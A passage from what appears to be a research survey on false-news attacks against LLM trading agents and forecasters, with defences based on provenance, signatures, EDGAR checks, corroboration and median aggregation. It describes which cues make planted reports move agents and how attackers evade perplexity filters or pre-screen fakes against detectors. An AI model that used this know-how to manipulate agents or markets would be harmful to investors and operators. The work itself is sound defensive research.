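Most of these changes were useful to the attacker, although any change counted as a success. Of the 543 decisions that changed in the test of news types, 474 became exactly the trade that the planted text favored. In another 60, bad news canceled a planned purchase without causing a sale, and only nine went against the planted text. Counting only the exact trades would lower the success rate from 55% to 48%.

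### Signs of credibility

A false report of a chief executive's arrest changed the agent's decision on all 15 stocks in all ten repetitions. When Wang and Saxena removed either the authority it cited or its urgent wording, the same claim no longer changed any decision. For several false reports, adding a warning that the news was unconfirmed cut their success by 60–80%. Wang and Saxena conclude that the agent reacts more to signs of credibility than to evidence.

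That conclusion rests on a small test, with five runs per wording and one stock for each report. It is also of little use to a defender, because a filter that removed those words would prevent the agent from reacting to genuine breaking news.

Adding unrelated news did not help either. Wang and Saxena surrounded the false report with up to 240 other headlines in tests on three stocks, and the decision still changed in all 60 runs. The extra headlines were general market commentary repeated from a pool of 12 items, and none concerned the company in the false report. The test therefore doesn't show whether a denial from the company, or a second report that contradicted the first, would have stopped the trade.

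### The money that moved

To see how these decisions would affect an account, Wang and Saxena tested the agent on two months of past prices for six stocks. The agent had $10,000 and could borrow another $10,000. Each planted text in favor of buying led it to buy about $16,000 of stock, roughly 80% of what it could spend.

False news did not always lose the agent money. A single planted item had almost no effect on the final balance. False good news repeated throughout the two months left the account with $1,309 more on average than it would have had without an attack. Most of that gain came from Micron, a chipmaker whose price rose strongly. The campaign also increased risk, with the account's largest fall from its peak growing by an average of 7.9 percentage points. Repeated false bad news cost the account $309 on average, because it kept the agent out of stocks that were rising.

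The $16,000 therefore measures the attacker's control over the agent's trading. The attacker chose the direction of the trade, but whether it made money depended on the market. An operator who checked only the profits could miss the attack, as in the simulations by Rizvani and colleagues. To profit from it, the attacker would need their own position in the stock, which Wang and Saxena did not test.

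### Newer models and real hoaxes

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, the survey in which Wang and Saxena introduce the FARSIGHT rating framework, includes a test that fills two of these gaps. The test uses three models from 2026 (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash), each already holding 300 shares.

The models saw a stock's recent prices and chose whether to buy, sell or hold. In half of the cases they also saw an unsourced one-line report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw the report. Luna sold in 77% of cases with the report and never without it. When the models sold, they sold all or nearly all of the shares.

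A false story about an SEC investigation had been one of the weaker ones against GPT-4o-mini, succeeding 29% of the time. The two tests used different models and instructions, but the difference is probably partly because GPT-4o-mini owned nothing to sell. The result also weakens the idea that a false report needs a named source, although mentioning the SEC may give this one some authority.

Wang and Saxena then replayed four hoaxes that had moved real markets, including the 2013 AP tweet and a fake press release that briefly cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion of its market value in 2000. The figures are the share of decisions in which each model sold.

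| Hoax | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulex press release, 2000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AP tweet about the White House, 2013 | under 4% | 99% | 96% |
| Fake Eli Lilly tweet, 2022 | 0% | 25% | 97% |
| Report of a Pentagon explosion, 2023 | under 4% | 99% | 90% |

Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions on the two explosion reports, and in 307 of them it wrote that the news needed confirmation. This caution seems promising, but Luna sold on the false press release every time, perhaps because a formal company announcement looks like confirmation.

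Testing with an old hoax can make an agent seem better at resisting false news than it is. The original AP tweet named Barack Obama, and with that wording Gemini sold in only 28% of cases. In most of the others, it mentioned the 2013 hack or called the item a hoax. When Wang and Saxena changed "Barack Obama" to "the President", Gemini sold in 96% of cases. It had apparently learned about the event in training and was not judging the claim. An attacker will write a new hoax, so a defender should test with new ones as well.

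### Attacks on other systems

Other researchers have attacked trading agents and similar systems with false or slanted text. Their success rates measure different things, so they are not directly comparable.

*AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on an agent that traded Bitcoin over 60 days in March and April 2023. The attacking system makes small changes to genuine news, such as altering a figure or the reason for a price move. It keeps only the items that still resemble the original and look hard to detect, and it learns from the agent's reactions which changes work. It also edits the agent's instructions to encourage habits such as overconfidence, which an attacker who can only post news could not do.

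The agent's decision changed on 16 of 60 days (26.67%), compared with 14 days without the edits to its instructions. One changed trade can alter what the agent owns on later days, so the 16 changes may not all be separate successes. The attack reduced the agent's return only slightly, from 23.5% to 22.3%, and three weaker attacks that Liu and colleagues tried for comparison raised it.

Liu and colleagues also tried a defense: they gave the agent a summary of recent price movements and of what had followed similar movements in the past, so that it could judge whether the news fitted the market. This cut the number of changed decisions from 16 to 11. The defense makes sense for news offered as an explanation of an existing trend. It should help less with a report of something that happened a minute ago, because the agent can't check such a report against past prices.

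In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) measured returns and did not report a success rate. Their agents started with $5,000 and traded about 100 large Nasdaq stocks in a one-month simulation without fees. An agent that chose its own tools and steps earned 7.8% without news and 11.6% with genuine news. When the researchers replaced the news about selected stocks with invented crises and breakthroughs, the agent earned 5.3%, less than it had earned without any news.

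A second agent, which followed a fixed sequence of steps, earned 5.8% with the false news. Yan and colleagues describe it as more resistant but give no result for the same agent with genuine news. In their other tests it earned only about 1% without an attack, which makes the comparison hard to interpret.

Slanted news can have a similar effect even when none of it is false. *Adversarial Feeds Steer LLM Agent Decisions Against Their Defaults* covers 2,785 decisions that four open models made after scrolling through a feed of posts. In the clearest cases, a one-sided feed raised the share of decisions favoring its side from 5% to 100%. A more advanced model kept its original choice.

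In a more careful rewrite of that study, *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context*, Usman (2026) acknowledges that the original feeds differed in tone, relevance and origin as well as in the side they took, and drops a claim that feeds could sway only undecided models. To isolate the effect of selection, Usman drew different sets of posts about remote work from a single balanced pool. A selection that favored office work changed 34 of 50 decisions by one small model, while another small model made the same choice in all 300 trials. Reordering the same posts had no clear effect. None of these decisions involved trading, but a social media feed that ranks posts about a stock could bias what a trading agent reads in the same way.

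In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) attacked forecasters, systems that read news and estimate how likely an event is. They used 500 questions with known answers and a collection of 17.4 million news articles. For each question, the forecaster searched the collection, kept the most relevant articles, summarized them and gave a probability. The attacker could only add articles to the collection.

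Of the forecasts that started on the wrong side of 50% for the attacker, one false article moved 56% across that line. Five articles moved 74%, and ten moved 89%. In one case, five false articles about missing reserves raised the estimated chance that Tether, a cryptocurrency company, would become insolvent in 2025 from 15% to 95%.

Some of these forecasts would have moved anyway. When Lu and Zhang reran the forecaster without an attack, 12% crossed the threshold by chance. Adding five neutral articles moved 30% of eligible forecasts upward, so false content accounts for about 44 of the 74 percentage points in the five-article test. They did not test one neutral article, so the 56% cannot be corrected exactly. The forecasters also used small open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are much weaker than the best current ones.

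In this experiment, the same articles moved the forecast by about 21 percentage points whether their label named a major news agency or an obscure website. The arrest report, by contrast, stopped working once it cited no authority. The results may differ because the forecaster worked from summaries, which could have dropped the publisher's name, while the trading agent read the authority's name in the report itself. Neither result suggests that a model can be left to judge sources by itself.

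The table sets the main results side by side.

| Study | What the attacker controlled | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Saxena | One item in the day's news | Any change in the action or quantity | 62% of runs |
| Liu and colleagues | Altered news every day and part of the agent's instructions | Any change in the decision to buy, sell or hold | 26.67% of days |
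| Yan and colleagues | All news about selected stocks | Return over one month | 11.6% fell to 5.3% |
| *Adversarial Feeds Steer LLM Agent Decisions Against Their Defaults* | The choice of posts in a feed | Share of decisions that the feed favored | 5% rose to 100% in the clearest cases |
| Lu and Zhang | One article in a large collection | Eligible forecasts that crossed 50% in the attacker's direction | 56% |

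Liu and colleagues gave their attacker far more access than Wang and Saxena did, and planted items made up 69% of the news that their agent retrieved, so the two rates don't show that a Bitcoin agent is half as easy to fool as a stock agent. A lower rate under a stronger attack could mean that the agent is sturdier, or that small edits to genuine news are less persuasive than an invented arrest.

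The denominators also differ. Lu and Zhang excluded forecasts that already agreed with the attacker, while Wang and Saxena kept decisions that a planted text could hardly change, such as when the agent already planned to buy and the false news was good. Chance also accounts for some of the changed forecasts, but not for the stock agent's changed decisions.

Two studies of trading pipelines add more measures. *Contagion on the Trading Floor* (2026) tracks how negative posts shift the beliefs of each agent in the pipeline, and *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (2026) scores how much of a false signal passes from one agent to the next. The rates are most useful for comparisons within a single study, where the researchers changed one thing and kept the rest the same.

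### What a filter can learn from the text

Suppose two posts report that police have arrested a chief executive. Only one is true, but both have the same length, tone and kind of source. A filter that uses only the text cannot tell them apart, so it has to block both or let both through.

Wang and Saxena argue that this limits every filter that judges one item at a time by its text. Their argument amounts to the inequality

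*TPR* − *FPR* ≤ *d*

where *TPR* is the share of false reports that the filter blocks and *FPR* is the share of genuine reports of the same kind that it blocks. The term *d* measures how much the two groups differ in the features that the filter can see, from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap. If *d* is 0.1, a filter that blocks 60% of the false reports must also block at least 50% of the genuine ones.

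A useful test of a false-news filter has to measure false positives separately on breaking news, the kind of story that the fakes imitate. If a feed carries 1,000 genuine items a day and ten of them report the sudden departure or arrest of an executive, a filter that blocks every such report has a false-positive rate of only 1% across the whole feed. But it removes all ten of the stories that the agent most needed to see.

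The inequality is hard to dispute, but its practical importance depends on how large *d* is, which Wang and Saxena did not measure on real news. Their indirect evidence is that the words that made their false reports work also appear in genuine ones.

Lu and Zhang measured one feature, perplexity, which is a score for how badly a language model predicts each next word in a text. Text written by a language model tends to score low because its word choices are predictable. In their test, the false articles had a median perplexity of 2.9, compared with 8.9 for genuine news.

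A filter that blocked low-scoring articles, with its threshold set at a 5% false-positive rate, removed every false article written with the default settings. It still removed 92% when a different model did the scoring. So the text of false and genuine news can differ greatly, and a simple filter can catch an attacker who doesn't try to hide the difference.

Lu and Zhang then had the false articles written in a less predictable style. The median score rose to 5.8, and the filter caught only 31% of the articles at the same 5% false-positive rate. Those that got through still moved 67% of eligible forecasts, compared with 74% for articles in the default style with no filter. This one easy change reduced the gap between *TPR* and *FPR* in the inequality from 95 percentage points to 26.

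The filter failed because it was designed to detect machine writing, which is only loosely connected to falsehood. It would let through a lie written by a person, and it could block a news agency's accurate but automated earnings summary. The test also used articles of 350 to 500 words. The filter would probably do worse on social media, where a 30-word post gives it much less text to measure.

Attackers can also use a detector to screen their own false news. Liu and colleagues' system ran its false news past one and discarded anything that looked suspicious or strayed too far from the original story. The attack changed decisions on 16 of the 60 days with this screening and on 11 without it. A defender who relies on a public detector should assume that the attacker has already tested the false news against it.

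Filtering for relevance can increase the share of false articles a forecaster reads. Lu and Zhang's forecaster rated each article's relevance from one to six. False articles scored 5.8 on average, against 3.4 for genuine ones, because their author had written them to fit the question. A stricter version of the forecaster kept at most five articles instead of ten. It dropped more genuine articles than false ones, and the false share of what remained rose from about 41% to 74%. The stricter version made better forecasts when there was no attack, but five false articles moved slightly more of its forecasts across the threshold, 77% compared with 74% for the original version.

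A language model is still subject to the inequality, even though it can compare a claim with what it knows about the world. That comparison helps when the claim is old or absurd, as Gemini's recognition of the AP tweet shows. Luna's refusal to sell on reports of explosions is harder to judge because Wang and Saxena did not show it genuine reports of the same kind, and it may well have asked for confirmation of those too. Waiting could still be the right choice, but the protection would then come from delaying every trade of that kind, not from spotting the false report.

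Even a perfect detector of false claims would have removed nothing in Usman's experiment, because the posts were ordinary opinions about remote work and none stated a false fact. A defender can find that kind of slant only by looking at the whole selection of posts or at who chose them.

A filter can reliably tell from the text what type of claim a story makes, and therefore where someone could check it. For example, it can recognize a claim that a regulator rejected Northfield's drug, without knowing whether the claim is true, and hold the order until a second step has looked for the notice. This suits the attacks that give the most control over the trade. In Wang and Saxena's tests, successful false reports about management produced the intended trade 97% of the time and those about regulation 91%, compared with 52% for vague talk about a stock. An attacker who needs a particular trade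 is therefore likely to invent an event that, if it were real, would leave a record with a company, a court or a regulator.

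## Checking where a claim came from

A filter can recognize the Northfield story as a claim about a regulator's decision, but that does not establish who published it, whether anyone has changed it since, or whether it is true. Provenance is verifiable evidence about the publisher and any later changes, but it cannot show that the publisher told the truth. A company can sign a false statement, and in France in 2016 an impostor sent out a true one.

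### Domains and signatures

The easiest check is on the domain, the name in a web address or after the @ in an email address. When a program fetches a page over an encrypted connection, a certificate shows that the page came from a server authorized for that domain. Email systems can run a similar check on messages. Neither check shows that the domain belongs to the company in the story, because anyone can register an unused name that resembles a real one. The operator therefore needs to compile a list of each company's exact domains in advance. The program must never take the "correct" address from the item it is checking.

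A digital signature also protects the wording. The publisher's software computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the text that changes if a single character changes, and combines it with a secret key:

*s* = Sign(*k*, *H*(*x*))

where *x* is the text, *H*(*x*) its hash, *k* the secret key and *s* the signature. The agent's software computes the hash again from the text it received and checks it against *s* with the publisher's public key. If someone has put a Cyrillic letter into "Northfield" along the way, or hidden a clause in the headline, the check fails.

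A valid signature means that someone with the key signed exactly these words. It doesn't show that the words are new, so an attacker could resend a genuine profit warning from two years ago. To prevent this, the signed text has to include its date, and the software has to reject old items.

A data vendor can sign every item it sends. This stops anyone between the vendor and the agent from altering headlines, which was one of the two routes open to the attacker in the study by Rizvani and colleagues. But the vendor's signature is still valid if the vendor has unknowingly copied a forged press release.

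### Content credentials for text

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, maintains a standard for attaching content credentials to files. A credential is a signed set of statements about where a file came from and what someone did to it. The technical specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, bases trust on the identity of the signer. C2PA (2025) states that a credential does not establish whether the recorded history is true. Checking one shows only that the record is well formed and that nobody has tampered with it.

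The standard also allows gaps in a file's history. If someone edits a file without updating its history, a later signer can attach a new credential, and a reader who trusts that signer can choose to trust the file. A valid credential on a news article may therefore show a trading agent only that an aggregator was the last to sign it. The agent's software has to check which organization signed, and whether the history goes back to the original publisher.

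C2PA's guidance for version 2.2 still gave text as an example of a format that cannot hold an embedded credential, so a publisher had to store the credential separately. Version 2.4 defines three ways to embed one in text, according to the page for a software library, *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*. A web page can carry the credential in its markup, a structured text file can carry it in a comment block, and plain text can carry it as a string of invisible characters that survives copying and pasting.

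A cleaning program should remove invisible characters and hidden markup, so if a credential is stored in them, an agent that cleans the page first will destroy it. The agent should check the credential on the raw copy of the page, then clean the text, and still treat any other invisible characters as suspicious. It also has to do the check before any model summarizes the article, because a signature on the original does not verify a summary.

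A missing credential proves little, because an attacker can remove one or never add one, and genuine publishers may not sign their text either. For now, credentials can give an agent a reason to trust some items more, but a missing credential doesn't justify rejecting an item.

### Filings straight from the SEC

EDGAR, the SEC's public database of company filings, is a better source for claims about US companies, and any program can read it. Wang and Saxena suggest that agents act only on claims the company itself has attested, for example in an EDGAR filing, but they say this needs infrastructure that nobody has yet. That may be true of signed posts and press releases, but EDGAR already provides it for filings. As they point out, an agent following this rule would miss genuine early rumors, because those have no attestation.

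The program should look up the company's SEC identification number in its own table, request the latest filings under that number, and read the form type, filing time and filer's name. Following a link in a news article does not replace this check, because the article's author chose the link.

The SEC has recently tightened access for the people who file. Since 15 September 2025, each filer has had to authorize specific individuals, who log in through their own accounts at Login.gov, the US government's sign-in service, with a second proof of identity such as a code (SEC, *Keep Filing—Enroll in EDGAR Next Now*, 2025). The old system let several people share one set of credentials, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Reminder*. Filers must now also confirm their account details every year. Those who had not enrolled by 19 December 2025 have to apply again with a notarized form,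 according to *EDGAR Next*, a guide by the law firm Dorsey.

These rules make it harder to file through somebody else's account and easier to trace who did it, but they don't ensure that what is filed is true. When asked about a false filing, an SEC spokesman told Fortune that filers are responsible for the truthfulness of what they file and that the agency receives about 4,000 filings a day (*SEC enables Avon stock scam and doesn't seem to care*, 2015).

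### Lists of trusted publishers

Many operators will start with a simpler method, an allow-list of publishers whose articles the agent may read. Lu and Zhang tested one on their forecasters, keeping the 2,000 publishers that appeared most often out of about 10,600 in their news collection.

When the false articles carried the names of obscure publishers, five of them moved 74% of forecasts across the 50% line without the allow-list and 14% with it, about the rate expected by chance. When there was no attack, forecasts were as accurate with the list as without it. But when Lu and Zhang put the names of listed outlets on the same articles, the share of forecasts moved across the line rose to 77%.

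The list failed because the publisher's name was a field in the article's record that the attacker could fill in. A list of names is useful only if the system confirms which publisher sent each item using something the attacker can't forge, such as a verified domain or a signature.

Two other weaknesses would remain even then. The list ranked publishers by how often they appeared, so a site that publishes a lot of rubbish could rank highly. The test also used questions from popular forecasting sites, and large outlets tend to cover the subjects of those questions. An agent that trades small companies may depend on a local newspaper or trade journal outside the top 2,000.

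The language model can't compensate for a forged source name. Lu and Zhang's forecasters ignored the publisher's label. Wang and Saxena's trading agent acted on the arrest report only when the text cited an authority such as federal investigators, but anyone can write such a citation. An attacker can exploit either behavior.

The origin check therefore has to run outside the model, in ordinary code, before the model reads the item. The code should identify the publisher from the connection, the signature or the filing record, and attach its own label. It should ignore any publisher's name that comes with the text. If the article cites federal investigators, that citation is part of the claim and needs checking too.

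Wang and Saxena surveyed 15 academic trading schemes and found none that described both checking where a news item came from and comparing it with other sources before acting on it.

### Hoaxes that came through genuine channels

All three models in Wang and Saxena's replay sold in response to the false Emulex press release, which had reached investors through a genuine wire service, Internet Wire. According to the SEC (2000), Mark Jakob, who had recently worked for Internet Wire, was losing over $97,000 on a bet that Emulex shares would fall. He emailed Internet Wire under an alias, claiming to act for Emulex, and it issued his release at 9:30 the next morning. The release reported an SEC investigation, the chief executive's resignation and a restatement of profits as losses.

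A news service ran a headline based on a press release about Emulex at 10:13. The share price fell by almost $61 over the next 16 minutes, until Nasdaq learned from Emulex that the release was false and halted trading. The shares closed at $105.75. Jakob, the defendant in the hoax, made over $241,000 and was later sentenced to 44 months in prison, according to the SEC's *Defendant in Emulex Hoax Sentenced* (2001).

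If Internet Wire had signed its feed, this fake release would still have arrived with a valid signature. Requiring a signature from Emulex itself would have exposed the fake, because Jakob had no company key. A phone call to Emulex would also have exposed it, and there were 43 minutes between the release and the headline in which to make one.

The Vinci hoax shows how a news agency can add its own credibility to a forgery. The French markets regulator, the Autorité des marchés financiers (AMF), set out the timeline in its *Décision n° 18 du 11 décembre 2019* (2020). At 16:05 on 22 November 2016, Bloomberg's Paris office received an email purportedly from Vinci, a large construction company. It said that Vinci's accounts were false and that the finance director had been dismissed. The email was carefully laid out and named Vinci's real executives, auditors and spokesman, but it came from a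 look-alike domain and gave a wrong mobile number for the spokesman.

Two journalists began publishing alerts about a minute later, before they could have read all 590 words. Vinci's shares fell by more than 18% within eight minutes. At 16:08 a colleague who used to cover Vinci warned them that someone had forged a Vinci release in 2014, and a quick look then showed that the domain was wrong. By 16:10 Bloomberg had a denial by phone. It began publishing corrections at 16:14, but Vinci did not post an official denial on its website until 17:02.

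In between, at 16:27, Bloomberg received a second email from another look-alike domain, in which someone posing as Vinci denied the first one. This email was also forged, but its denial was correct. An agent that accepted any denial as confirmation that the first email was fake would have reached the right conclusion by trusting an impostor, and might have believed whatever the impostor wrote next.

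A comparison with a list of exact domains would have caught both emails. Bloomberg had a tool for this, which showed mail from approved addresses in green and mail from unknown ones in red. But Bloomberg was still rolling it out, and it covered only eight of the 40 companies in France's main stock index, so genuine mail from the other 32, including Vinci, also appeared in red. Journalists could dismiss the warning with one click, and neither of the two journalists involved was using the tool to check senders. A trading agent with an incomplete list would have the same problem, because an operator who sees warnings for most genuine companies will soon learn to ignore them.

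The AMF fined Bloomberg €5 million for publishing information about Vinci that it should have known was false. An appeal court cut the fine to €3 million, and France's highest civil court upheld that amount in *Freedom of the press and the protection of financial markets* (2024). The fine gives news agencies a reason to check what they publish, but it doesn't help an agent that has already sold. An agent on Bloomberg's feed would have seen only genuine Bloomberg alerts, not the email behind them. Its best defense would have been to check Vinci's own website, where the announcement did not appear.

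Even a filing fetched directly from EDGAR can be false. On 14 May 2015, a firm calling itself PTG Capital Partners filed an offer to buy the cosmetics company Avon, whose shares rose 20%, according to the SEC (2015). The SEC traced the filing to Bulgaria and later dropped PTG from the case after concluding that the firm was fictitious.

PTG could file its offer without breaking into Avon's account, because outsiders can file certain documents about a company, such as a takeover offer, and these appear among that company's filings. According to Fortune, PTG needed only its own EDGAR username and password, which the SEC did not verify. The SEC (2017) alleged that a false offer for Fitbit, filed the same way on 10 November 2016, briefly raised Fitbit's share price. According to the SEC (2018), the supposed buyer was again a company that did not exist.

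The current login rules might deter some of these filers, but they don't verify that a bidder has the money. A program can protect itself by checking which company each filing concerns and who filed it. Avon was named only as the target. A rule against buying on an outsider's filing until the target has responded, in its own filing or on its own website, would have stopped the trade.

In the fourth case, attackers took over the SEC's own X account and, on 9 January 2024, falsely announced that the agency had approved exchange-traded funds that hold bitcoin. Fortune's *The SEC's X account got hacked by a 25-year-old* (2024) reported that the SEC's chair soon denied it from a personal account. Bitcoin rose by more than $1,000 and then fell by more than $2,000 after the correction, according to 1819 News' *Huntsville man sentenced to 14 months in prison*. The Justice Department later announced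 a 14-month prison sentence for one of the conspirators, who had taken control of the phone number linked to the account.

The account was real, so it would have passed every check. The post was also plausible, since the SEC did approve the funds the next day. But an approval is a formal order, and the SEC had not issued one. An agent that waited for the order on the SEC's website would have ignored the post and could still have traded on the real news.

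In all four cases, checking the supposed source through a channel other than the one that carried the claim would have turned up nothing. This check is more useful than a higher standard for publishers, because Bloomberg, EDGAR and the SEC's account would all have met any reasonable standard.

### Which record should exist

Where to look depends on the type of claim. US companies report many important events to the SEC on Form 8-K, generally within four business days. If a finance director resigns on a Monday, the filing is due by Friday, so finding no filing on Tuesday doesn't disprove the resignation.

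Companies often announce such news sooner, because the main US exchanges require them to disclose important developments promptly. The first record is then usually a press release on the company's website, and the 8-K follows as confirmation. Foreign companies that file Form 6-K instead do not have the four-day deadline.

The table applies to US companies. Its last column describes a cautious default.

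| Claim | Record that should exist | How soon | What the agent does until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings figure | The company's results release, then an 8-K containing it | At the announced time; the 8-K within four business days of the release, often the same day | Ignores figures from anyone else and waits for the release |
| Merger | A statement from the target and an 8-K on the signed agreement; for an offer made directly to shareholders, the bidder's filing and the target's response | The 8-K within four business days of signing; the bidder's filing on the day the offer opens; the target's response within ten business days | Does not buy on the bidder's word alone |
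| Executive's departure | A company release and an 8-K, for directors and the most senior officers | Within four business days of the resignation notice or dismissal | Makes no new purchases, keeps existing shares and checks the company's website |
| Executive's arrest | A court record or a statement from prosecutors; no 8-K rule covers an arrest as such | Often within a day or two, but with no deadline for the company | Places no order on the report and alerts a person |

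Earnings claims are the easiest to check because companies usually announce the release date in advance. A figure that appears on an unknown site a week before that date is almost certainly a guess, a leak or a lie. A company can issue an early profit warning, but it would also do that through its own channels.

A merger is harder to check because the four days start when the companies sign an agreement, and they may talk for months before that without having to file anything. A true report of talks can therefore lack an official record, and the agent has to decide whether matching reports from independent sources are enough.

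This method works worst for arrests. Police may hold someone for hours before a public record appears, a court can seal the case, and a foreign court may publish nothing online. Yet a false report of an arrest changed the decision on all 15 stocks in Wang and Saxena's study. The agent will sometimes fail to react to a genuine arrest while the price falls, and the operator should accept that before turning the rule on.

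The list of records and the addresses where the program looks for them have to be set in code. A language model can sort a story into one of the four rows, but it shouldn't choose where to verify it, since a planted article can recommend a website that confirms its false claim. After the Vinci hoax, the AMF advised companies to watch for look-alike domains and to keep a draft denial ready, which would shorten the time everyone else has to wait for a denial.

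### What waiting costs

Wang and Saxena list typical price moves from earlier research. A merger target's shares rise about 16%, and a company's shares fall about 6% when its finance director leaves. They also say that the chance to profit from news fades within seconds to minutes, although they don't measure this. If they are right, an agent that waits for an 8-K will miss nearly all of the move.

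The loss from waiting is smaller than those figures suggest, because part of the move has usually happened before the agent can trade. Suppose an agent owns a stock and reads bad news. Let *M* be the fall that true news would cause, *f* the share of that fall that has already happened, and *p* the probability that the news is true. If the news is true, waiting costs the agent the rest of the fall, (1 − *f*)*M*. If the news is false and the price recovers, selling now costs it *fM*. Selling at once is better on average only if

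*p*(1 − *f*)*M* > (1 − *p*)*fM*

which simplifies to *p* > *f*. The agent should sell only if it is more confident in the story than the price already implies.

Suppose an agent holds $10,000 of a company's shares and reads a report that the finance director has left, which would lower the shares' value by 6%, or $600, in total. If a third of that fall has already happened, waiting costs another $400 if the report is true, and selling costs $200 if it is false and the price recovers. To sell, the agent needs to be only slightly more than a third sure that the report is true. Once 90% of the fall has happened, waiting costs at most $60 and selling can cost $540, so the agent needs to be more than 90% sure. A retail agent that takes a minute to answer will often be closer to the second situation, where waiting costs little.

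The same arithmetic applies to good news. The false bid for Avon offered $18.75 a share, a premium of 181%, according to Fox Business' *SEC Sues Over Alleged Hoax Avon Buyout Bid*. The shares rose only 20%, as if traders thought the bid had about a one-in-nine chance of succeeding. A filing from an unknown firm was not enough evidence to justify more confidence.

The calculation is least reliable when nobody else has noticed the story. The price has not moved, so *f* is zero and almost any suspicion seems to justify a sale. In a large stock, a mistaken sale may cost little more than fees. But in a thinly traded one, the agent's own order can push the price down, and the attacker may be the buyer. The formula also needs a value for *p*, and a model that can be swayed by a confident sentence is a poor source for it. The operator can get a better estimate from past cases by tracking how often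 each type of claim from each type of source turned out to have a matching record.

The agent also needs to limit how long it waits. For a departure, it might check the company's website every minute for an hour, then check EDGAR until the four business days are over, and discard the claim if no record has appeared. While it waits, it could take a smaller position than it would on confirmed news. If the record appears, the agent should decide again at the current price, because the order it would have placed on the first report may no longer make sense.

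## Requiring independent sources to agree

Merger talks and some arrests leave no public record at first, so the agent can check a claim about them only against other news reports. A claim is corroborated when sources that did not copy it from one another confirm it, and the hard part is checking that they did not copy it.

### How much a second report adds

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows what a report is worth. In its odds form it reads

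*O*(*H* | *R*) = *O*(*H*) × *P*(*R* | *H*) / *P*(*R* | not *H*)

where *H* is the claim, *R* is the report, and *O* is the odds, meaning the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. It measures how much more likely the report is to appear if the claim is true than if it is false.

In an invented example, the odds that police arrest a particular chief executive on a given night are 1 to 10,000. A certain kind of report appears on half of the nights when there is an arrest and on 1% of the nights when there isn't, so its likelihood ratio is 50. One report raises the odds to 50 to 10,000, a probability of about 0.5%. A second independent report raises them to 2,500 to 10,000, a probability of 20%. A third raises them to 12.5 to 1, a probability of about 93%.

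Multiplying the ratios is valid only if a mistake by one publisher doesn't make the same mistake by another more likely. If the second and third publishers repeat whatever the first one posts, true or false, their reports have a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probability stays at 0.5%. An agent that treated the three reports as independent would assign the story a probability of 93%.

Most copying falls between these extremes because some editors check a story before repeating it. If each of the two later publishers repeats 90% of true stories and 45% of false ones, each repetition doubles the odds that the story is true. The probability that it is true then reaches only about 2%.

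A deliberate attack makes the number of reports even less informative, since someone who can plant one report can plant thirty. Suppose attackers aim an arrest hoax at this company on one night in 1,000. However many reports they write, the full set appears on at least one in 1,000 nights without an arrest, so its combined likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1,000. The odds of a real arrest therefore stay at or below 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%. Only reports from sources that the attackers can neither write to nor trick into repeating the hoax can raise the probability further.

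### Three publishers, one mistake

On 7 April 2025, while share prices were falling over new US tariffs, reputable outlets repeated a single false claim. Posts on X said that Kevin Hassett, a senior White House economic adviser, had said President Trump was considering a 90-day pause in tariffs for every country except China. A Fox News interviewer had asked Hassett about such a pause that morning, and he had answered only that the president would decide. The posts probably garbled that exchange.

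An account called Walter Bloomberg, which has many followers and no connection to the Bloomberg news agency, helped spread the claim. The business channel CNBC then showed the claim in an on-screen banner, and Reuters published a story that drew on CNBC. US shares jumped by several percent, then fell back when the White House called the report fake news. CNBC later said it had aired unconfirmed information, and Reuters withdrew its story.

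An agent following all three would have seen an X account, a television channel and an international news agency agree. Checking the publishers would not have helped, because CNBC and Reuters were genuine. Neither had separate evidence of what Hassett had said, so their reports added little to the original post.

The claim was also plausible. Two days later Trump announced a 90-day pause for most countries while raising tariffs on China to 125%, as the online chronicle That Noisy Trump's *Day 80* records. Plausibility raises the starting odds in the formula. If a reader had given the pause odds of 1 to 10 beforehand, a single report with a ratio of 50 would have raised its probability to 83%. But a report about a widely expected event should get a lower ratio, because people are already guessing and some guesses get reported as news.

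### Judging each item alone

In isolate-then-aggregate, the model judges each item in a separate call, so one false article cannot affect how it reads the rest. Ordinary code then combines the answers, for example by taking the median of the probabilities or a majority vote.

Taking the median forecast limits the influence of planted items when they are a minority. Suppose *m* of the system's *n* forecasts come from planted items, and *m* is less than half of *n*. At least half of all forecasts, and therefore more than *m*, are at or above the median, so at least one of these is genuine. The same is true at or below the median, so the median must lie between the lowest and highest genuine forecasts. If *m* is more than half of *n*, the attacker can give every planted item the same forecast and the median will equal it.

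When planted articles are a minority, the median forecast stays within the range of the genuine ones, but it can still move enough to change a trade. For example, if five genuine articles about a drug rejection produce forecasts of 10%, 15%, 20%, 30% and 60%, the median is 20%. Two planted articles at 95% raise it to 30%. Four raise it to 60%, and an agent that sells above 50% would now sell. Six planted articles, now a majority, raise it to 95%. The median gives the most protection when the genuine forecasts are close together.

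Votes work similarly. If the winning answer leads the runner-up by *A* − *B* votes among the genuine items, then *k*′ planted items can add at most *k*′ votes to the runner-up. The winner is safe if

*A* − *B* > *k*′

With nine genuine items split six to three, one planted item changes nothing. With a split of five to four, it forces a tie.

### What RobustRAG guarantees

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) turned this argument into a defense called RobustRAG in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. It is for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems, which search a collection of documents and have a model answer from the passages they find. RobustRAG decides multiple-choice answers by majority vote. For short written answers, it extracts keywords from each separate response and counts each keyword at most once per response, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating a word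 in one passage. It then asks the model for a final answer based only on the common keywords.

The guarantee applies to one question at a time. Let *r*′ be an answer the system could give under attack, *a* the correct answer and *M* a score for how well they match. The system has τ-robustness if

*M*(*r*′, *a*) ≥ τ

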